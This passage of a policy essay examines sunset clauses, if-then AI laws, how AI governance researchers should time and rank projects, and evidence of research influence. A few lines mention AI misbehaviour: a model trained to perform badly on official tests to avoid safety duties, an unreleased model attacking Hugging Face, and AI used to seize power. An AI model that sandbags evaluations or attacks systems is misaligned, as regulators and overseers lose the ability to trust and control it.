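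American states have tried sunset clauses for whole agencies. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states soon followed. About a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system and has abolished dozens of agencies, though it has renewed most. The Texas deadlines also give politicians something to bargain with. In 2017, during a dispute over unrelated bills, the legislature failed to renew several agencies, including the one that licenses doctors, and the governor had to call a special session.

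These are well-known examples rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often temporary laws are renewed. They do suggest that a temporary law tends to survive when the people who benefit from it are organised, and is more likely to lapse when its opponents are organised. A sunset clause on strict rules for frontier developers would be risky, because the developers could defeat the rules just by blocking a renewal vote. A sunset clause on a ban on state AI laws would probably do little, because the same companies would press Congress to renew the ban.

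### Review duties and delegated definitions

A duty to review a law is weaker than a sunset clause, but safer for rules that people still need. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to report regularly on how the Act is working. Neither review changes the law unless legislators act on it.

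Canada sets a deadline for reviewing its banking law, which lapses unless Parliament renews it, normally every five years. Nobody gains from letting the whole law lapse, so ministers and banks prepare for each renewal, and Parliament usually amends the law at the same time. An AI law with a similar deadline might give government and companies a similar reason to negotiate if it included something companies valued, such as a single national standard.

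Legislators can also leave a definition to an agency, as Winter and Bullock recommend for frontier models. Delegation makes protections easier to extend but also easier to remove, because an agency can narrow a definition under pressure from companies. In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so Congress would have to state plainly what an agency may change.

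Some kinds of law need fewer updates. Bullock mentions the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who would require companies to manage their risks but let them choose how. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, would make AI companies pay for certain harms even if they had been careful, and would require them to carry insurance. Neither approach requires legislators to predict how AI will cause harm. But a company that causes harm far beyond its assets and insurance cannot pay for it, so liability is weakest against the largest disasters.

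### If-then rules and temporary commitments

An if-then law takes effect only when a specified condition is met. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany proposes that legislatures pass many such laws now. For example, unemployment benefits would rise automatically if AI led to heavy job losses, and stricter safety duties would begin if models reached a certain level of ability. He also suggests sliding scales, under which restrictions tighten gradually as models improve.

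Several companies have already made if-then promises of this kind. Skladany finds them insufficient because they don't cover every company, carry no penalties, and leave each company to decide what is safe enough. A law could fix all three problems. Companies would also know in advance what to expect.

An if-then law addresses the biggest weakness of waiting, that the legislature may not act when the time comes. Because the law has already passed, nobody has to assemble a majority in a crisis. Legislators may also agree more easily on a response to a danger that some of them think will never happen. Ball's public promise about SB 1047 worked similarly, though it committed only him.

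Choosing the trigger is difficult. METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, but its tests are already unreliable above 16 hours, so a law could not rely on them for a higher trigger. A company might also train its model to do badly on the official test to avoid the duties. If unemployment rises during a recession, economists may argue for years about whether AI caused it. Letting an independent body declare that the trigger has been met, using several kinds of evidence, would make the rules harder to evade, but it would bring back some of the delay and political pressure that automatic rules are meant to avoid.

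A badly chosen trigger in an adaptive law could stay in the statute for decades, just like a badly chosen definition. Skladany thinks adaptive laws sacrifice no flexibility, since legislators could always amend them, but the evidence on persistence makes this doubtful.

MacAskill recommends temporary laws for subjects such as AI rights. In his essay for Forethought, he suggests that such a law could expire once the world had done a certain amount of computing, rather than after a fixed number of years. If the limit were 20 times what the world's computers do this year, the law would last 20 years if computing stayed at this year's level, but only a little over four years if it doubled every year. The law would therefore come up for renewal sooner if AI was changing the world faster. However, somebody would have to measure the world's computing, and companies and armies might not want to report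 theirs.

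## What the argument implies for AI governance research

Researchers have a timing problem much like that of legislatures. A study cannot influence a vote that has already happened, but if it appears ten years before the vote, it may answer a question that no longer matters. If AI governance research is urgent because it can improve decisions in time, researchers have to choose their subjects and the length of their projects partly based on when those decisions will be made.

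### Reasons to work early or late

In 2014 Toby Ord compared the value of early and late work on risks to humanity's survival. His main reason for waiting was that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell how likely it is and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that companies would have done the same work anyway.

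Other considerations favour starting early. The sooner researchers change direction, the more effort they save. Skills acquired early stay useful for longer. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work by other people. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so adding people at the last minute doesn't speed it up much.

Ord concluded that researchers in 2014 should mostly choose a direction, build skills and recruit, and leave most research on specific risks for later decades. He thought early research on specific risks could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. But he wanted some specialist research early, partly to find out whether a risk was credible and partly to win the respect of other academics.

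These guesses depended on the danger being distant. In a survey Ord used, the typical expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the most prominent researchers said 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038. Congress also has detailed bills before it, so a lawyer studying federal preemption can work from an actual text. Nearsightedness is no longer much of a problem for questions like preemption, but it is still a serious one for questions such as whether AI systems should own property.

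### When a window is closing

Suppose a policy window closes at a steady rate of 25% a year, so the chance that it is still open after t years is e^(−0.25t). That chance is 0.78 at the end of a one-year project and 0.37 at the end of a four-year project. The longer project is therefore the better choice only if its results, delivered in time, would be worth more than about 2.1 times as much as those of the shorter one.

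The rate makes a large difference:

| Rate at which the window closes | Still open after one year | Still open after four years | How much more the four-year project must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 95% | 82% | 1.2 times |
| 25% a year | 78% | 37% | 2.1 times |
| 50% a year | 61% | 14% | 4.5 times |
| 100% a year | 37% | 2% | 20 times |

This comparison ignores the three years a researcher has left after finishing the short study. Suppose she writes four one-year studies in a row, each on a different subject, and the windows for all four are open today and close at 25% a year. She can expect to finish about 2.2 of them in time (0.78 + 0.61 + 0.47 + 0.37). To match their combined expected value, the four-year study would have to be worth about six times as much as one of hers.

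Policy windows also reopen, which favours longer projects. The Utah legislator whose AI bill died in the state Senate plans to bring it back. If a missed window has a 50% chance of reopening while the study is still useful, the chance of being in time rises to 0.89 for the one-year project and 0.68 for the four-year project. The four-year project then needs to be worth only 1.3 times as much as the one-year project.

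Uncertainty about how fast a window will close also favors longer projects. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 50% a year. Averaged over the two rates, a four-year project has a 48% chance of finishing in time and a one-year project has a 78% chance, so the four-year project must be worth 1.6 times as much to match the shorter one. At the average rate of 27.5%, it would have to be worth 2.3 times as much. The requirement is lower under uncertainty because most of the longer project's chance of finishing in time comes from the case where the window closes slowly.

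In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord makes a similar calculation for a book, which he thinks takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have any influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%, so the book keeps about 80% of its value, which corresponds to a closing rate of about 4.5% a year. He guesses that, after allowing for AI timelines, someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

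But a window of opportunity can also close for reasons other than the arrival of transformative AI. A bill can pass or fail within months, so Ord's low rate is better suited to a book about how democracies should control AI than to an analysis of one clause in a bill.

If transformative AI arrives in 2035, Ord thinks other companies may be leading by then and the public may want very different regulation. A four-year study should therefore address questions likely to matter for that long, such as how agencies acquire new powers, rather than the revenue thresholds in this year's bill. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balance of approaches.

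### Questions to leave for AI

If AI can soon do a year of legal research in an afternoon, a scholar who starts today may gain little. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a general version of this argument. If superintelligence turns against people, no other preparation will have mattered. If it does what people want, they can ask it to solve their remaining problems. On this argument, people should work now only on making AI safe.

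MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They see little point in searching by hand for new drugs that AI will soon find much faster. They would also mostly postpone work on nanotechnology and on technology that changes people's preferences, but would like a few people to become experts in these areas.

They reject the general argument because some decisions must be made before AI can help. For example, a small group might seize power using only moderately capable AI. A more capable system could not restore the balance later, because the group would control it.

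Some agreements are easier to reach while nobody knows who will benefit. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once particular people expect AI to give them that power, they will resist limits on that power. Processes such as treaty negotiations, professional training and terms of office take years, however fast AI can think.

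A numerical example shows why it matters that laws persist. Suppose a good answer to a legal question is worth 1 unit a year. A scholar can supply it in one year, and AI will be able to supply it in three. If officials can adopt the answer whenever it appears, the scholar's work adds 2 units. Now suppose the legislature will settle the question in two years and then leave the law unchanged for 20. The scholar's answer is worth 20 units if legislators follow it, and the answer from AI comes too late to be worth anything.

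Researchers can therefore leave a question for AI if the decision is distant or easy to change. A two-year survey of how 50 states define negligence is a poor use of time if AI can soon do it in a day. Research on who may command police AI is more urgent, because a government could adopt bad rules before AI can help and then defend them. Legislators also have to trust the AI's answer, and they would have good reason to hesitate before asking a company's AI how much power that company should have.

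Someone also has to make AI's help usable for governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs can't easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Changing the procurement and privacy rules that restrict their access could take years. Researchers can collect data and write precise questions in advance, so that officials get useful answers sooner. LawAI has started a programme on automated governance, which studies how governments and the companies they regulate could use AI for tasks such as checking compliance.

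### What the field has chosen to study

LawAI's predecessor, the Legal Priorities Project, began by asking which subjects legal scholars should study. In its first announcement, the project explained that its founders wanted to make this question a research field of its own. Winter told Hear This Idea that scholars should use first principles and evidence to choose among questions.

*Legal priorities research* (Winter and colleagues, 2021) set out the Legal Priorities Project's agenda. Its four main subjects were AI, synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and legal research itself, with space governance and animal law left for later. In its annual report for 2022, the project said it planned to write more for policymakers and hoped to hire a senior researcher to work on advanced AI under US law. LawAI says that its founders later became convinced that AI was the most important legal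 challenge of the time, and dropped everything else.

Ord thought people should make this kind of change of direction early. But the change also concentrated the organisation's risk. If AI develops slowly, or if engineered pandemics turn out to be the greater danger, a group with four subjects would have been better placed than a group with one.

Allan Dafoe, who led the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks that most of the value of governance research lies outside the written results. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) asks what would help the people who will eventually make important decisions, such as generals, diplomats and heads of companies. A paper with the right answer might help, but so might an adviser they trust, a shared understanding of the danger, or a network of experts who already know one another. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value comes from assets like these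 last three, which researchers build up while they write papers.

He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his ideas helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, Soviet intentions, the technical details of bomb-making and the negotiators' personalities. No blueprint from the 1930s could have allowed for all that, but an expert who understood the subject and had the negotiators' trust could have adapted to it.

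The 80% is Dafoe's personal estimate, and as the head of a research centre he had an interest in a theory that values training researchers. He also qualifies it, expecting written results to matter more as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent, such as when somebody has to draft a new institution's constitution. Parts of AI law have reached that stage since 2020. Legislators choosing between two wordings of a preemption clause, for example, need to know how courts would read each one.

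*Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review by Matthijs Maas of LawAI, divides the field's work into clarifying problems, identifying options for addressing them, and advancing particular proposals. Maas thinks the field's research programmes are unclear both to people in the field and to outsiders. Of these three kinds of work, proposals go out of date fastest because they depend on the politics of the moment. A good account of a problem can stay useful through several bills, and it helps other researchers choose a direction.

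LawAI now divides its work partly by how soon people need it. Its US team studies regulators' existing powers, how laws can take advantage of computing power being easy to measure, and what liability and insurance would do without new legislation. Its EU team works on general-purpose models and is writing a detailed legal commentary with the University of Cambridge. A third team, Legal Frontiers, develops new legal ideas such as law-following AI, and expects most of the eventual benefit to come from other scholars and officials.

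In May 2026, LawAI also published a list of subjects that Legal Frontiers might take up next, including how to regulate AI that companies use internally. Two months later, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. A researcher who had started work on the subject in 2025 would have had something to offer Congress in August 2026, while one who started after the attack would still have been reading the background literature.

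### A rule for ranking projects

The framework of significance, persistence and contingency measures how much a decision matters. Ranking research projects also requires estimating how likely each project is to change the decision, whether it will finish in time, and how much work it will take.

score = (yearly value × survival × contingency × chance of changing the decision × chance of finishing in time) ÷ years of work

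Persistence is survival multiplied by contingency. Research on a neglected subject is more likely to change the decision, because the tenth study of a subject usually adds less than the first. Lead time matters because a longer project takes more work and is more likely to finish after the window for influencing the decision has closed.

Three sample questions show how the rule works. The numbers are invented.

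- **Preemption.** Which state laws would a federal ban on state AI rules displace? The decision is worth 5 units a year for 30 years, with a contingency of one half, so 75 units are at stake. Many lawyers are already studying it.
- **Government AI.** Whose reading of the law should a government's AI agents follow? The decision is worth 10 units a year for 30 years, with a contingency of one half, so 150 units are at stake. Few people are studying it.
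- **AI property.** Should AI systems be able to own property? The decision is worth 10 units a year for 50 years, with a contingency of 0.3. There is only a one-in-five chance that AI systems ever do enough business for the answer to matter, so 30 units are at stake. Hardly anyone is studying it.

| Question | Value at stake | Chance that one study changes the decision | Length of study | Rate at which the window closes | Score |
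|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | 75 | 0.5% | 6 months | 100% a year | 0.45 |
| Government AI | 150 | 2% | 2 years | 25% a year | 0.91 |
| AI property | 30 | 3% | 3 years | 5% a year | 0.26 |

Government AI ranks first here, but its lead depends on few other groups studying it. If more groups took it up and the chance that one more study would change the decision fell to 0.9%, its score would drop to 0.41, slightly below preemption's.

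AI property ranks last and is also the easiest topic to postpone. If the window closes at a rate of 5% a year, there is a 78% chance that it will still be open in five years, and by then people should know more about what AI systems are like. A scholar could still usefully spend a month now working out how to write an expiry date into any early law on the subject.

An expert who has studied preemption for years might write a memo in two weeks that is as likely to change the decision as the six-month study. The memo would score about 9, far above anything in the table, but that score leaves out the years the expert spent learning the subject, which produced much of the memo's value. The best preparation for a short window may therefore be a long project on a related subject, which is roughly what Dafoe's theory implies.

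The rule works better for comparing projects than for measuring them. Nobody knows whether a study has a 2% or a 0.2% chance of changing a decision, and a tenfold error would reverse most of these rankings. Researchers could still use the rule to see which of their assumptions a choice depends on.

### Evidence that research changes decisions

Most of the evidence that research has influenced AI law comes from the organisations that did the research.

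LawAI reports that Winter advised the European AI Office on the law during the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. On its website, LawAI claims to have "significantly shaped regulatory implementation" in the EU. As an adviser, Winter had access to the people who made the decisions, but his role doesn't show what they would have decided without him, and LawAI doesn't point to a passage that he changed. An outsider could compare the Code's several public drafts with the comments that different groups submitted, but a close match could mean only that several people had the same idea.

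In April 2025, LawAI commented on the draft of California's report on frontier AI, asking for substantive changes on definitions, whistleblower protection, and liability. It was satisfied with the final version, but many others also commented, so its satisfaction is only weak evidence of its influence.

There is better evidence that the California report itself influenced SB 53. When Senator Scott Wiener filed the bill in January 2025, it was only a statement of intent. In February he added whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, but not yet a requirement that developers publish safety plans. The report came out in June and recommended more transparency, and in July Wiener added the transparency requirements. Governor Newsom, who had commissioned the report, signed the bill that September, and his office said the law built on the report's recommendations.

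Politicians often cite experts to support what they already wanted to do. Wiener had proposed compulsory safety plans a year earlier in SB 1047, so that idea did not come from the report. The report more likely influenced the law's reliance on disclosure and made it easier for the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, to sign the later bill. If so, the report's contingency could be substantial, because without the signature New York and Congress would have had no Californian text to copy.

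The evidence about the moratorium on state AI laws is weaker. LawAI says it briefed congressional staff and its memos circulated widely. Press coverage confirms that journalists used its analysis. One of its main arguments concerned the Byrd Rule, which lets senators remove provisions from a budget bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. But the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on such questions, let a version of the moratorium stay in the bill. The moratorium failed later, when Senator Blackburn abandoned her deal with Senator Cruz.

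LawAI had also analysed that deal before the vote. Blackburn said the wording did not protect the people who most needed protection, and campaigners for children and artists said much the same. The memos may have helped some of them explain what was wrong with the deal. Nobody has shown that it would have survived without the memos.

Training is easier to check. LawAI reports that two of its former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025 and that two more scholars and a former summer fellow were due to join in 2026, which staff lists could confirm. But LawAI received 6,089 applications for its fellowships in 2025, so it could choose very able people, some of whom would probably have found similar jobs without its help.

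An independent evaluator could help. The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research outside academic journals, considered reviewing legal scholarship but has not gone ahead, mainly because it is still looking for an experienced legal scholar to help lead the work (Reinstein, 2026, *Curating and evaluating high-impact legal research*). More simply, research groups could themselves record, before a vote, which changes they want and how likely each one is to happen anyway. After 20 or 30 decisions, they could see from the record whether their efforts made much difference or they had mostly asked for changes that were already coming.

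The known cases therefore give only modest support to the premise that research improves decisions. They show that officials read legal research and sometimes ask for it, and the California case suggests that a report changed a law. They do not show whether the changes were improvements.

### Not knowing which way the effects run

Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for our inability to tell whether the long-run effects of an action will be good or bad. A law that requires audits of AI models might prevent an accident in 2030. The same law might also raise costs for small developers and leave one large company so powerful that by 2045 it controls its own regulator. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of that outcome, and it might matter more than the accident.

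Persistence makes choosing the wrong law worse, since a law that lasts twice as long has twice as long to do harm. Suppose a law will be worth either 100 units or −100 units, and a researcher is 55% confident that it is good. The expected value of passing it is only 10 units. If more research could identify a version that is 65% likely to be good, the expected value would rise to 30. When people are this uncertain, it can be better to spend the next year researching which law would be good than campaigning for one.

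Research can also backfire. If a memo explains why a preemption order would fail in court, the government's lawyers can use it to write a stronger order.

Some people answer that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweighs these doubts because the future is so large. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that believing extinction is likely tends to weaken this case. In a simple model, each century that humanity survives is worth 1 unit and the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If that risk is 20%, surviving the present century is worth 5 units on average (1 ÷ 0.20), because a later disaster will probably end humanity within a few centuries. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.05 units. If the risk is only 2%, survival is worth 50 units and the same reduction is worth 0.5 units.

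The case becomes much stronger if the risk is high now but will later fall to almost nothing, so people who rely on it have to defend that forecast. Winter's claim about decades does not depend on that forecast.

### Urgency and fundraising

An organisation that tells donors its work is becoming more urgent stands to gain if they believe it. In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project hoped to raise at least $1.1 million to keep operating at the same level for another year. LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025 and plans to grow its staff by half in each of the next two years. It thanks foundations and individual donors without naming them. LawAI says it is independent of commercial and political influence, but readers can't easily check that without knowing who funds its research.

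The judgement of an interested party should therefore count for little where the evidence is thin, such as on how much legal research influences votes. The claim about urgency could still be true, and the evidence on how long laws last came from economists and political scientists with no stake in AI law.

Funders can also influence which questions researchers ask, even without changing their answers. If most of the money in a field comes from people who worry about superintelligence, young lawyers will find more fellowships on that subject than on wrongful decisions by welfare agencies. Research groups could publish the names of large donors and list the projects they turned down. They could also say what evidence would persuade them that their work had become less urgent, which would help readers tell whether their claims of urgency are forecasts or advertising.

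### Harms that already exist

AI systems already harm many people, for example through surveillance, biased decisions about loans and jobs, or fabricated recordings before elections. Critics worry that research on distant dangers takes talent and attention away from these harms.

The evidence on persistence supports work on present harms as well as distant dangers. Freitas-Groff's results don't suggest that laws against present harms last less time than laws against future ones. A rule on biased lending that stays in force for 40 years because legislators passed it now would help people throughout that period. Nearsightedness is also much less of a problem for present harms, because researchers can see the harm and measure whether a remedy works.

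Present harms score lower on neglect, since far more lawyers already work on discrimination and privacy than on AI agents that command police. They may also score lower on significance if AI becomes as powerful as many forecasters expect. Under the same ranking rule, someone who doubts those forecasts should rank present harms higher.

Many projects serve both purposes. A regulator that learns to inspect biased hiring systems acquires staff and powers it will need to inspect more dangerous systems. Fabricated recordings that mislead voters also weaken their ability to remove a government that abuses AI.

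### Who sets the agenda

LawAI's main offices are in Washington and Cambridge, and most of the decisions the field studies are made in the United States or the European Union. These decisions will also affect people elsewhere. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined how African governments see AI. They read in full 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, dating from 2023 to 2026, and the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They rated how much each document emphasised development and safety.

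All 13 national strategies strongly emphasized development. Six gave safety little attention, and only Nigeria's and Morocco's made it a high priority. When governments discussed risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs. They said very little about AI concentrating power in a few countries or companies.

These ratings depend on the two researchers' judgement and describe what governments say in public, which may differ from what they do. Public statements can also differ from each other. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly high on safety, but its speeches scored low. The sample also leaves out most of the continent, since most African states have no AI strategy.

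Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments should pay more attention to safety and join the international bodies that are setting the rules. They cite other work showing that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and that safety tests designed elsewhere do not work reliably in African settings, partly because of differences in language and infrastructure. Like Winter, they expect today's rules to shape AI for decades, but they do not test this premise.

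Their results could also mean that governments with urgent shortages of electricity, schools and hospitals simply have different priorities, which researchers writing an agenda in Washington or Cambridge will treat as a lack of awareness. Iluobe and Selvan reject the idea that safety is a luxury for later, because disinformation and surveillance are already causing harm in Africa and dependence on foreign technology is growing. But these reasons support work on the harms that African governments already talk about at least as much as work on superintelligence.

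Under the ranking rule, this objection has some force. Few scholars study AI law in countries that are about to write their first AI law, so one good study there could be much more likely to change the outcome than another study of preemption in the United States. Researchers could usefully study the terms a government should demand when it buys AI from a foreign company, including tests in local languages and the right to switch suppliers. A health ministry could use the findings in its next contract, whether or not transformative AI arrives.
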